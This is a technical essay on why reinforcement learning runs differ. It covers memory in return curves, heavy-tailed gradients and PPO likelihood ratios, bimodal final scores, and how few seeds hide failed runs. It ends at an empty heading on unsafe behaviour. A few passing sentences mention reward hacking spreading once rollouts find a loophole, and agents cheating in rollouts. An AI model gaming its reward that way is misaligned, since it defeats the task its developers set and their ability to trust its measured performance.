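The simplest learning rules suggest that memory in returns should be short. In one that *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) discusses, the agent keeps an estimate *V* of its expected reward and moves it a fraction η of the way towards each new reward *r*:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \eta\,(r_t - V_t)$$

If the rewards are independent and their distribution stays fixed, this is an AR(1) series with φ = 1 − η, so its memory is short. Even so, with η = 0.001, a run of 10,000 steps contains only about five effective observations.

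In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) come closest to testing real return curves for memory. They measure how much a run fluctuates over time separately from how much runs differ from one another. To measure fluctuation over time, they difference each curve and take the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, within a sliding window. Differencing removes the trend, which would otherwise make a steadily improving agent look unstable. To compare runs, they smooth each curve to remove fast fluctuations and take the interquartile range across runs at the same point in training.

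The two kinds of variation do not always occur together. SAC and TD3, two algorithms for continuous control, had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable during training, both over time and across runs.

Chan and colleagues chose differencing because they believed return curves accumulate shocks, as a random walk does, instead of returning to a trend. They tested this on four algorithms and 60 Atari games, with five runs of each combination and about 200 evaluations per run. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test, whose null hypothesis is a random walk, rejected that hypothesis for 72% of the original curves and 92% of the differenced ones.

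The 72% rejection rate fits poorly with their reading that the curves accumulate shocks. If every curve were a random walk, a test at the 5% level should reject that hypothesis for about 5% of them. Noisy evaluations of a true random walk can cause extra false rejections, so some of the curves may still accumulate shocks. The test provides little evidence about long memory, because a stationary long-memory series is not a random walk either.

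Differencing also removes most of the slow movement in which long memory would appear. This is appropriate for measuring fast fluctuations, but it means that slow swings are counted as differences between runs. Comparing runs at a single point cannot distinguish an agent in a long temporary slump from one that has settled permanently at a lower score.

The Atari curves are public and could be used for a first estimate of *H*. Log-periodogram regression on a single curve of 200 evaluations has a standard error of about 0.17, which is too large to be useful. One could instead estimate *H* from the difference between two runs for each of the 240 combinations of game and algorithm, then average the estimates. This would cut the standard error to about 0.01, but the average would still need to be checked against simulated curves.

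### Accidents that reinforce themselves

Runs can stay different even when the noise has no long memory. In the cascade that Nagarajan and colleagues described, actions change the training data and the data change later actions, so a chance early action can become more likely to recur. If two strategies earn equal rewards and the agent happens to try one more often at first, it gets better at that one through practice and then chooses it even more often.

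A Pólya urn shows where this can lead. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next is 2/3. The share of red balls swings widely at first, then settles at a random value because each new ball changes it less. Across many urns, the final shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

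The draws from one urn have exactly the same statistics as tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, so an estimator of *H* would return about 0.5 and miss the dependence. After 10,000 draws, an observer would know that urn's share with a standard error of at most 0.005, but would still know nothing about the spread between urns. The dependence shows only across many urns, where the colours of any two draws from the same urn have a correlation of 1/3, whether the draws are adjacent or a million apart.

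Under stationary long memory, by contrast, all runs fluctuate around the same mean. A single run that is long enough gives an accurate estimate of that mean, though the estimate converges slowly.

Real agents don't have to settle permanently as urns do. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, analysed an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions with noisy rewards. It learns by a natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each update to control how much the choice probabilities change. If *x* is the probability of the first action, its average change per step is approximately

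$$u(x) = \alpha\,x(1-x)(r_1-r_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}(1-2x)\,m$$

where α is the learning rate, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the average rewards, and *m* depends on the noise in the rewards. Fabbricatore and Palyulin compare the first term to natural selection, since it favours the better action. The second resembles mutation and pushes *x* back towards one half. Random fluctuations, like genetic drift, come on top.

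If the two actions have the same expected reward, the selection term vanishes and *x* wanders. When the agent measures rewards relative to their average, *m* equals the reward variance σ², and the expected value of *x* returns to one half with a time constant of 1/(α²σ²). For α = 0.01 and σ = 1, that is 10,000 steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, the agent would look permanently committed to one action, even though the process has short memory and the reward noise is independent.

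Escape is harder under an ordinary policy gradient, which lacks the rescaling. By the same kind of calculation, the typical change in *x* is proportional to [*x*(1 − *x*)]^1.5. An agent that takes one action 99% of the time therefore changes about 127 times more slowly than one that chooses evenly between two actions, because it rarely tries the alternative. This kind of feedback might explain runs that fail early and never recover. Reward hacking, which Deng and colleagues model in *SimHack*, could spread the same way once a few rollouts find a loophole.

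### Telling the explanations apart

One way to distinguish long memory from runs that have settled at different levels is to train many runs, average each over a long stretch after learning has levelled off, and see how the spread of those averages depends on the length of the stretch. With long memory at *H* = 0.9, a stretch ten times as long should reduce the spread by 21%. If the runs have settled at different levels, the spread should stop falling. With ten runs, the estimated spread is uncertain by about 24%, so this test would need closer to a hundred.

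A sharper test is branching, in which the experimenter copies one checkpoint many times and continues each copy with a new seed. For an urn that is evenly split when copied, the standard deviation of the copies' final shares is 0.29 if they start before the first draw, 0.14 after 10 draws, 0.05 after 100 and 0.016 after 1,000. Late copies therefore stay close to the share the urn had already reached. Under stationary long memory, late copies would also start close together, but they would eventually spread as widely as early ones and fluctuate around the common mean.

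The copies need the same stored experience and optimiser settings as the original, because these can carry memory too. The learning rate should also stay constant, since lowering it would by itself keep late branches together.

An experimenter could test whether the agent's own data keep the runs apart by continuing to train checkpoints from several runs on rollouts from one shared agent, and a second set on their own rollouts. Branching alone can't show this. If the runs converge only when they share data, feedback from their own data was keeping them apart.

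## Heavy tails: definition and origin in gradient noise

Heavy tails describe how large a single value can get, and a series can have them with or without long memory. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. By this definition, which Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020) use in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, the lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal) has a heavy tail. A power law has a heavier one:

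$$P(X > x) \approx c\,x^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 3, values above 2*x* are always eight times rarer than values above *x*. Under a normal distribution, values beyond six standard deviations are about 1.4 million times rarer than values beyond three.

The tail index α determines which powers of *X* have a finite average. For large *x*, values near *x* contribute to the average of *X*^*p* in proportion to *x*^(*p*−1−α), and these contributions add up to a finite total only if *p* < α.

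| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| α ≤ 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1 < α ≤ 2 | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |
| 2 < α ≤ 4 | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
| α > 4 | Finite | Finite | Finite |

All of these averages are finite for a lognormal, so a heavy tail alone doesn't imply infinite variance.

Researchers also use the term loosely. A skewed distribution, such as the exponential, need not have a heavy tail. Two clusters don't make a heavy tail either. More detector runs like those of Choi and colleagues would add to the groups of successes and failures without producing ever more extreme scores. A few outliers may have a separate cause, such as a software fault, whereas under a power law extreme values come from the same process as ordinary ones, and the largest of *n* values grows roughly as *n*^(1/α).

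A quantity with fixed limits can't have a heavy tail. In *Beyond Scalar Critics*, Liu, Chen and colleagues call language models' returns "long-tailed" when the reward is nearly always one of two values. Such returns can be very lopsided, but their variance is finite.

### Kurtosis and the Hill estimator

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and large deviations raise it steeply. But a high kurtosis doesn't show that a distribution has a power-law tail. A metric that is 1 in 1% of runs and 0 in the rest has a kurtosis of 98 and no tail.

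In small samples, kurtosis can also miss extreme values. Its highest possible value for *n* observations is *n*²/(*n* − 1) − 3, which occurs when all observations but one are equal. With five runs that is 3.25, so even an extreme outlier gives a kurtosis close to that of a normal distribution. If α is 4 or less, the true kurtosis doesn't exist, and the sample value keeps rising as data accumulate. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) reports this rise in simulated data with α = 2. Kurtosis values are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size.

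The Hill estimator targets α directly. It uses the *k* largest observations and measures how far they lie above the next largest, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}$$

where *X*₍₁₎ is the largest. For a true power law the standard error is about α/√*k*. An evaluator with 60 training runs who treats the top six as the tail would have an error of about 41%, so an estimate of 3 would be compatible with both infinite variance and finite kurtosis. A larger *k* reduces this error but brings in observations from the body of the distribution, where the power law may not hold.

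The estimator also returns a number when the data don't follow a power law. It gives about 3.4 for the top 10% of a large normal sample, which looks like a fairly heavy tail, and about 7.7 for the top 1%. An estimate that keeps rising as the cutoff moves outward is a sign of a lighter tail, but detecting the rise takes thousands of observations.

### How ordinary training can produce a power law

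Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts the learning rate times the batch gradient from the weights at each step. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, show that this can produce heavy tails even when the data have none. Their simplest example has one weight *W*, which the method adjusts to predict *Y* from *X*. Both are independent standard normal variables, so the best weight is 0. With a learning rate of ½ and one example per step, the update is

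$$W' = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}X^2\right)W - \tfrac{1}{2}XY$$

The first term multiplies the current weight by a random number, and the second adds a random kick. On about 95% of steps, *X* is between −2 and 2, so the multiplier is smaller than 1 in size and shrinks the weight towards 0. On the remaining steps, the method overshoots. If *X* = 3, the multiplier is −3.5, so a weight of 2 becomes about −7. Several such steps close together compound into a spike. The kicks keep the weight from dying away to 0, so the next run of large multipliers can amplify it again.

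The tail index follows from requiring the distribution to stay the same after a step. Suppose that P(|*W*| > *t*) is *ct*^(−α) for large *t*, where the kick hardly matters. Multiplying *W* by a random *A* changes this probability to *ct*^(−α) times the average of |*A*|^α. The two agree only if

$$\mathrm{E}\,|A|^{\alpha} = 1, \qquad A = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}X^2$$

The average is 0.75 for α = 2 and about 2.56 for α = 4, so the solution lies between 2 and 4. Hodgkinson and Mahoney put it at about 2.90. The weight therefore has finite variance (exactly 1) but infinite kurtosis.

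They then simulated ten million steps and fitted a power law to the tail. The fitted index was 2.95 ± 0.06, which agrees with the theory, but a likelihood ratio test could not rule out a lognormal. This happened even though the theory guarantees a power law here and the sample is far larger than any collection of training runs, so a good fit is not enough to show that real runs follow a power law.

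Larger learning rates and smaller batches make the tail heavier. In this example, the variance becomes infinite once the average of *A*² reaches 1, at a learning rate of 2/3, although the weight still settles into a fixed distribution at rates just above that. With batches of ten examples, the threshold rises to 5/3 because averaging makes extreme multipliers rarer. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that learning rate and batch size affect the tail in the same way for linear regression with many weights and normally distributed inputs.

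Hodgkinson and Mahoney saw a similar pattern in a small neural network that predicted wine quality. The fitted tail index of its update sizes fell from 4.1 to 3.0 as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.025, and from 6.0 to 3.0 as the batch shrank from ten examples to one. A fitted index can be misleading, as it was for Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Adam's plotted distribution had very light tails, but its index of 2.1 suggests a heavier tail than the 2.9 of plain gradient descent. The distribution's unusual shape had probably distorted the fit.

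The theory describes the distribution that weights approach when training continues for a long time at a fixed learning rate. Many real runs lower the rate and stop, so their weights may never reach that distribution.

### Gradients in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. PPO collects a batch of experience and then updates the policy many times on the same data. Two numbers multiply each sample's contribution to the policy gradient:

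- The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the agent's estimate of what to expect.
- The likelihood ratio is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data.

Either number can be very large for a few samples. PPO limits the second, the ratio, by clipping. Once the ratio moves outside a set range around 1, often 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the update favours, the sample stops contributing to the policy gradient.

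Garg and colleagues measured the gradients of individual samples in eight simulated robot-control tasks, with 30 seeds. They computed the fourth root of the kurtosis of the gradient sizes in a batch of 64. This value is about 1.3 for a normal distribution. They looked separately at the first update on each new batch of experience, when every likelihood ratio is still 1.

At these first updates, kurtosis rose as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the rise, so the advantages were the source. Most of the extreme values were negative advantages, which came from actions that turned out much worse than the agent had estimated.

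Garg and colleagues then followed 320 successive updates on one batch, using a version of PPO without clipping. The kurtosis of the policy gradients rose further as the updated policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, especially early in training. This time the rise came from the likelihood ratios. The normal distribution shows how easily they can become heavy-tailed. If both policies draw an action from a normal distribution with the same mean, but the new one has a larger standard deviation σ₁ than the old one's σ₂, the ratio has a tail index of

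$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}$$

A standard deviation 10% larger gives an index of 5.8, and one 41% larger gives 2, where the variance becomes infinite.

Clipping offset most of the tail growth that came from reusing data, but it did not address the advantages, so the tails still grew slowly over training. When Garg and colleagues also clipped large negative advantages, performance improved on five of the eight tasks, though they had tuned the threshold for performance on each task. They also tried replacing PPO's clipping with a robust average of the gradients, which limits the influence of outliers. This performed nearly as well as standard PPO on seven tasks, which supports their view that clipping helps mainly by limiting extreme gradients.

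The study shows that extreme gradients became more common, but it doesn't show that they follow a power law. With 64 samples, the fourth root of the kurtosis can't exceed 2.8, so this measure barely distinguishes a tail index of 3 from one of 1.5.

Cho and Xu (2026), in *Ordered Policy Optimization*, fit tail indices to PPO's likelihood ratios rather than its gradients. Converted to α, their estimates for six robot-control tasks range from 1.0 to 2.2, and five of the six imply infinite variance. However, three of the six are too close to 2 to tell whether the variance is infinite, and the fit was worst on the two tasks with the heaviest estimated tails. On one of those two, the estimate is just below 1, which would mean an infinite mean. That is impossible, because a likelihood ratio averages at most 1 under the policy that collected the data. Cho and Xu point out that clipping limits how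 much the ratios contribute to the update but doesn't make the ratios themselves less extreme.

### Language models

Reinforcement learning on language models uses likelihood ratios too, and these are more volatile for long answers. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new policy, the answer's ratio is about 21,000.

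The problem is worst in asynchronous training, where some machines write rollouts while others update the model, so the rollouts come from a policy several updates old. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a model with seven billion weights on mathematics problems, using rollouts up to ten updates old. They tracked the effective sample size, here the number of equally weighted rollouts that would give the same precision:

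$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of rollout *i*, its likelihood ratio. If one rollout in a batch of 64 has 63 times the weight of each of the others, the batch is worth only about four rollouts. In the experiment, the effective sample size collapsed first, and then the reward and the accuracy on test problems dropped sharply. This happened even though the training method capped each rollout's weight at 8.

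Huang and colleagues call the weights "heavy-tailed" based on their concentration, not on a fitted tail index. A lognormal may describe them better than a power law, because each weight is a product of many roughly independent terms, so its logarithm is a sum that is close to normal. Hodgkinson and Mahoney's weight follows a power law because new noise is added at every step, which does not happen in the likelihood ratio of a single answer.

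Other experiments measured the effect of removing clipping. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing it from GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, made the gradient about 200 times larger and turned its direction by about 51 degrees. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), training became unstable without clipping, but stayed stable when the researchers kept clipping and stopped multiplying by the importance ratio. Both results show that large ratios can dominate an update, but this can happen even if the ratios don't follow a power law.

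Tail measurements on language models come mostly from training other than reinforcement learning. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares gradient errors from fine-tuning a model with four billion weights to samples from a fitted heavy-tailed distribution, and the histograms look alike. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimates a tail index for gradient noise in a small model trained on general text. Its estimator, which Umut Şimşekli and colleagues first applied to gradients in 2019, assumes that a gradient's components, one per weight, are independent and equally noisy. When Garg and colleagues tested the estimator on normally distributed data with strongly dependent components, it gave an index of 1.1, although the correct value on its scale was 2.

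### Across coordinates or over time

The same assumption is behind a dispute about whether gradient noise has heavy tails. Şimşekli and colleagues had pooled the coordinates of a gradient and concluded that it does. In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue that pooling mixes variation across weights with variation across batches. They held the 62,006 weights of an image classifier fixed and computed the gradient for 5,000 batches of 100 images. They arranged the results in a table with one row per weight and one column per batch, then tested the rows and columns separately for heavy tails.

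| Values tested together | Consistent with a power law | Consistent with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates in one batch | 81.8% of batches | 0.3% of batches |
| One coordinate over all batches | 0% of weights | 66.8% of weights |

The power law across coordinates arises because some weights have much larger gradients than others. Mixing normal distributions of different widths is enough to produce extreme values. If 99% of coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have one of 10, the pooled values have a kurtosis of about 77, although every coordinate is exactly normal. Only the variation from batch to batch matters as noise in training, and Xie and colleagues found no power laws in it.

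Their evidence undermines claims that rest on pooled coordinates. It is weaker evidence that the noise is normal, since a third of the weights fitted neither distribution, and passing a test only means that the data did not contradict the distribution being tested. Larger batches also bring the noise closer to normal, because they average over more images.

The result also does not contradict the theory of Hodgkinson and Mahoney, because Xie and colleagues held the weights fixed. In the one-weight example, the gradient at any fixed *W* has finite moments of every order, and the power law appears only when *W* moves and the multipliers compound. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) still gives this mechanism as the main theoretical reason to expect power laws in the size of gradients during training. Settling the question would require tracking single coordinates while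 the weights move and separating the noise from changes in the average gradient.

The objection to pooling does not apply to the PPO study either, because Garg and colleagues compared the sizes of whole gradients from different samples, so differences between coordinates could not have created the extremes. But they measured gradients from single samples, and an update averages 64 of them. If the variance is finite, this averaging removes much of the excess kurtosis.

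### From gradients to outcomes

A true power law in the gradients does not necessarily produce one in the trained agent's behaviour, because many training programs clip the whole gradient, shrinking it whenever its size exceeds a limit. In the one-weight example, capping the size of each update would remove the power law, because a weight far from 0 could no longer overshoot to a point even farther away on the other side.

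Adaptive step sizes have a similar effect. Adam divides each weight's step by a measure of the size of its recent gradients, so a spike also increases the divisor. At the usual settings, no spike can move a weight by more than about seven times the learning rate in a single update.

Only unbounded quantities can have infinite variance, with the effect it has on averages. The share of rollouts in which an agent cheats lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across runs can't exceed 0.5, however heavy-tailed the gradient noise was.

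Extreme gradients can still affect a bounded outcome by pushing a run into a different regime. In a tool-use experiment by Huang and colleagues, a run with capped weights had a brief spike in gradient size and then collapsed. If such spikes cause some runs to collapse but not others, the final scores will form two clusters instead of a power-law tail. However, the spike may have been an early symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. An experimenter could test this by branching the run just before the spike and applying the extreme update in only one branch.

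Runs can also produce very different agents without any extreme gradients, through the feedback between actions and training data that Nagarajan and colleagues described. Measuring gradient tails therefore can't replace measuring how the trained agents differ.

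## How final performance varies between runs

Most scores have fixed limits, which rule out a power-law tail across runs and also cap the variance. If every score lies between *a* and *b*, and the mean is μ, then

$$\sigma^2 \le (b-\mu)(\mu-a)$$

The two sides are equal only when every run scores exactly *a* or exactly *b*. Tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot-control problems, are scored from 0 to 1,000, so the standard deviation can be at most 500. For bounded scores, the problems come from skew, separate clusters of good and bad runs, and rare failures.

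### A hundred runs per task

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC, running each algorithm 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, 48 of them from the Control Suite. They measured performance by the average return over a whole run, which reflects how quickly an agent learned as well as how good it became.

Only about 32% of the 118 distributions passed the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality at the 5% level, whereas about 95% should pass if all were normal. With 100 runs, the test can detect departures too small to matter, but the histograms also show large ones. Some have one lopsided peak and others have two peaks. On pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored around 0.

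Papers often report the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, and these failures lay outside that band. If a share *p* of runs scores 0 and the rest score *S*, the mean is (1 − *p*)*S* and the standard deviation is *S*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). For *p* = 0.3, the band runs from 0.24*S*, well above the failed runs, to 1.16*S*, higher than any run scored. The failures fall outside the band whenever they make up less than half the runs. Similarly, averaging the learning curves step by step on this task gives a mean curve that no single run followed.

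Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs, as a share of the possible range of scores:

$$\text{percentile range} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m}$$

Here *U*⁽ˣ⁾ is the *x*-th percentile, and *M* and *m* are the highest and lowest possible scores. For the 11 tasks outside the Control Suite, which lack simple limits, *M* and *m* are the highest and lowest returns in the experiments.

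The Control Suite experiments also included TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The table gives averages over 21 tasks. It leaves out any task on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200, because runs that all fail have nearly equal scores and would look reliable.

| Algorithm | Steps per run | Percentile range, whole run | Percentile range, last 100,000 steps |
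|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 33.4% |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 17.5% |

The spread between runs persists at the end of training and is wider then for PPO and SAC, so it doesn't come only from including the early episodes. For comparison, in supervised learning, Tanaka and Mahmood trained image classifiers and an object detector 100 times each, and the percentile range never exceeded 5%.

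A better algorithm doesn't necessarily give more consistent runs. On five Atari games, Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning, raised the average median score from 23% to 57% of the possible range. The percentile range, which measures the spread between runs, fell only from 17% to 14%, though this was a much smaller spread relative to the median.

When about 5% of runs fail, two careful experiments on the same recipe can report very different percentile ranges. With 100 runs, the 5th percentile is the fifth-lowest score. If each run has a 5% chance of failing, five or more fail in about 56% of experiments, and the range then includes the whole gap between failure and success. In the other 44%, it covers only successful runs.

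Tanaka and Mahmood used the measure to test two changes to the agents' networks. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside each layer. Penultimate-layer normalisation scales the output of the second-to-last layer to a vector of length 1. With PPO, these changes generally narrowed the range or raised the median, most clearly when used together. With SAC, the range barely changed, and on some tasks it grew. They left the other settings at their defaults, so retuning SAC might give a different result.

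### Why some runs never start learning

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) introduced penultimate-layer normalisation in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, where they set out to explain failed runs. They trained DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from images, on the five Control Suite tasks where earlier results had varied most, with 40 seeds per task. On the walking task, several runs had not improved after 500 of the 1,000 training episodes, and most of those never did. The other runs had similar scores. The mean score was 769, with a standard deviation of 350. The highest possible standard deviation for that mean is 421, so most runs must have scored near the top or the bottom of the scale.

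Bad starting weights don't seem to explain why some runs do poorly. Bjorck and colleagues trained ten pairs of runs per task. The runs in each pair shared their starting weights and first experience but differed in all later random choices, and the scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. This seems to conflict with the Breakout experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues, where starting weights alone produced the largest spread, but that experiment removed every other source of chance. The two results are consistent if different starting weights are enough to make runs diverge but don't determine which runs do well.

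The environment was not unusually sensitive to changes in actions either, since a trained agent's score fell gradually as the researchers replaced more of its actions with random ones. Poor image processing did not explain the failures, because starting runs with the image layers of a successful run only reduced the average standard deviation from 181 to 174.

The cause they did find is in the last step of computing an action. The network outputs a number *z* for each joint, and tanh squeezes it into the allowed range from −1 to 1. Training changes the weights in proportion to tanh's slope, 1 − tanh²(*z*), which is 1 at *z* = 0 but only about 0.01 at *z* = 3 and 0.0002 at *z* = 5. In the failed runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1 throughout, so *z* was on the flat part of the curve and the weights hardly changed. The agent still tried other actions, because it adds random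 noise after the tanh, but it could barely learn from them. All runs seemed to begin in this state, and most got out of it.

Failed runs in this experiment therefore had gradients that were too small, not too large. Clipping large gradients did not help, and the standard deviation on the walking task was about 425 with clipping. Keeping the outputs small reduced it, to about 7 with penultimate-layer normalisation and to 15 with a small penalty on large outputs.

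Bjorck and colleagues then combined both remedies with extra training of the image layers early in the run, and again used 40 seeds:

| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 122 | 228 | 76 | 59 |
| Finger turn (hard) | 279 | 654 | 221 | 183 |
| Hopper hop | 176 | 231 | 90 | 41 |
| Reacher (hard) | 678 | 893 | 167 | 120 |
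| Walker walk | 769 | 964 | 350 | 6 |

The walking task improved so much because failed runs had caused nearly all of its variance. Much of the variance on the finger and reacher tasks remained. Both tasks rarely give rewards, as do most of the tasks that still varied widely when the researchers extended the experiment to 21 tasks. Two further changes, aimed at tasks with rare rewards, reduced the average standard deviation across all 21 to less than a third of the original.

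These results show that a large spread can have a specific, fixable cause. The fix may not work for other algorithms, as the SAC results show. Bjorck and colleagues studied one agent and used only ten seeds for 16 of the 21 tasks.

### Averages that describe no run

Failure can also be the usual outcome. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained deep Q-learning agents 250 times on CartPole, a pole-balancing problem, with widely used default settings. About 70% of the runs had an average return near 20, no better than random actions, and about 30% were near 250. The overall mean of about 89 is misleading because almost no run scored near it.

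A study with three runs would usually miss even that mean. If every run scored exactly 20 or 250, the possible results would be:

| Successful runs out of three | Probability | Mean the study would report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 20 |
| 1 | 44% | 97 |
| 2 | 19% | 173 |
| 3 | 3% | 250 |

One research group could conclude that the method fails completely while another reports twice its true average, with neither making a mistake.

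Settings are also harder to choose when returns fall into two clusters. On Puddle World, a navigation task, Patterson and colleagues found one cluster of returns near −600 and another near −200. Lowering the learning rate moved more runs into the better cluster but did not improve the best runs. On CartPole, the learning rate with the highest average return differed from the one with the best worst-case return, so choosing by the average can raise the risk of a failed run.

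To measure the effect on published comparisons, they ran four algorithms on six small problems, 250 times at every setting. They then simulated 10,000 papers that each drew a sample of those runs, tuned the settings and ranked the algorithms. With three runs, the share of papers with a wrong ranking ranged from 7% on CartPole to 54% on CliffWorld, another navigation task. With 30 runs it was 22% on the worst problem, and with 100 runs it was at most 1%. Some of these errors come from choosing the wrong settings, so the error rates reflect more than the uncertainty of a single mean.

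Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also found clusters outside reinforcement learning, in language models trained by next-word prediction. They trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Researchers who train only one model per size could therefore mistake a gradual change in the odds of success for a sudden new ability.

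They also made 80 copies of a pretrained model with half a billion weights, replaced the last layers of each copy with random values, and continued training. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, one group of models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. The other group scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The low-scoring group disappeared with more than 20% MMLU data, and also when a model three times as large was trained on the 10% mixture.

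Exact-match scoring can create clusters artificially, because an almost correct answer counts as wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much probability the models gave to the correct answers, and the two groups remained. However, replacing whole layers with random values disturbs a model far more than changing the seed of a reinforcement learning run. The experiment shows that language models can split into clusters, but it provides little evidence of how often they do so in reinforcement learning.

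### Closer agreement between language model runs

Two studies that repeated reinforcement learning on language model agents found much less variation. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights on programming problems in three nearly identical runs. Average success ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the benchmarks they had used during development, and from 26.5% to 28.5% on others. The checkpoints came from different steps and one run used a different learning rate. These differences would tend to widen the gap between runs, which makes the agreement more convincing.

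Much of the remaining gap was measurement noise. When Raoof and colleagues tested one checkpoint twice, the results differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks. But averaging over benchmarks can hide larger differences between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the three runs scored 13.5%, 12.4% and 8.6%.

In the main run, the training reward peaked at 0.51 around step 35 and later collapsed to 0.14. Three exported checkpoints are not enough to show whether a repeat run would collapse at the same step, or at all.

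In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine learning projects, using three seeds for each of two reward schemes. They evaluated every run after 100 updates. On tasks similar to the training tasks, the three runs with the new scheme succeeded 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% of the time, a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation was 1.0 point for the older scheme on those tasks, and for both schemes on less familiar tasks.

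The three runs agree more closely than sampling error alone would normally allow. Each success rate comes from 250 attempts, and if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard error would be 2.9 points. The real error is smaller if the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Reusing the same evaluation seeds for every run may have reduced the differences further. Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation well. Even if the scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 1.0 point is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 6.3 points.

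Some of this agreement is to be expected. All of Yu and colleagues' runs started from one fine-tuned checkpoint that already solved 44% of the familiar tasks, so no run had to find its first reward from scratch, as the walking agents had to. Sharing a checkpoint also excludes any variation from the fine-tuning stage. The scores are averages over many tasks, so a loss on one can offset a gain on another, whereas each control agent learned a single task. Behaviours other than task success, including unsafe behaviour, can still vary widely between runs, as some did in the Greek reasoning models.

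### What a few runs can miss

Three runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution. Two high scores and one low one could come from two clusters, a single lopsided peak or a software fault. Recognising two clusters takes at least two runs in each, so at least four in total. Even with five runs, a 30% failure rate produces at least two failures and two successes only 44% of the time.

Often there is no low score to interpret. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs include no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*:

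| True failure rate | No failure in 3 runs | No failure in 5 runs | No failure in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

A recipe that fails as often as PPO on pendulum-swingup would look reliable in about one in six studies with five seeds. If 5% of runs fail, about three in four such studies would include no failed runs. No statistic computed from those five scores can reveal the missing cluster of failed runs, and the standard deviation will be misleadingly small.

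The two language model studies report nine runs in total, and none of the nine tested checkpoints was a clear failure. If each run had a 30% chance of failing, this would happen only 4% of the time, so failures that common are unlikely. With a 5% chance, it would happen 63% of the time. Ruling out the 5% rate would take 59 runs without a failure. Raoof and colleagues' main run took about 46 hours on 24 graphics processors, so 59 such runs would occupy the same machines for nearly four months.

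## How unsafe behaviour varies between runs

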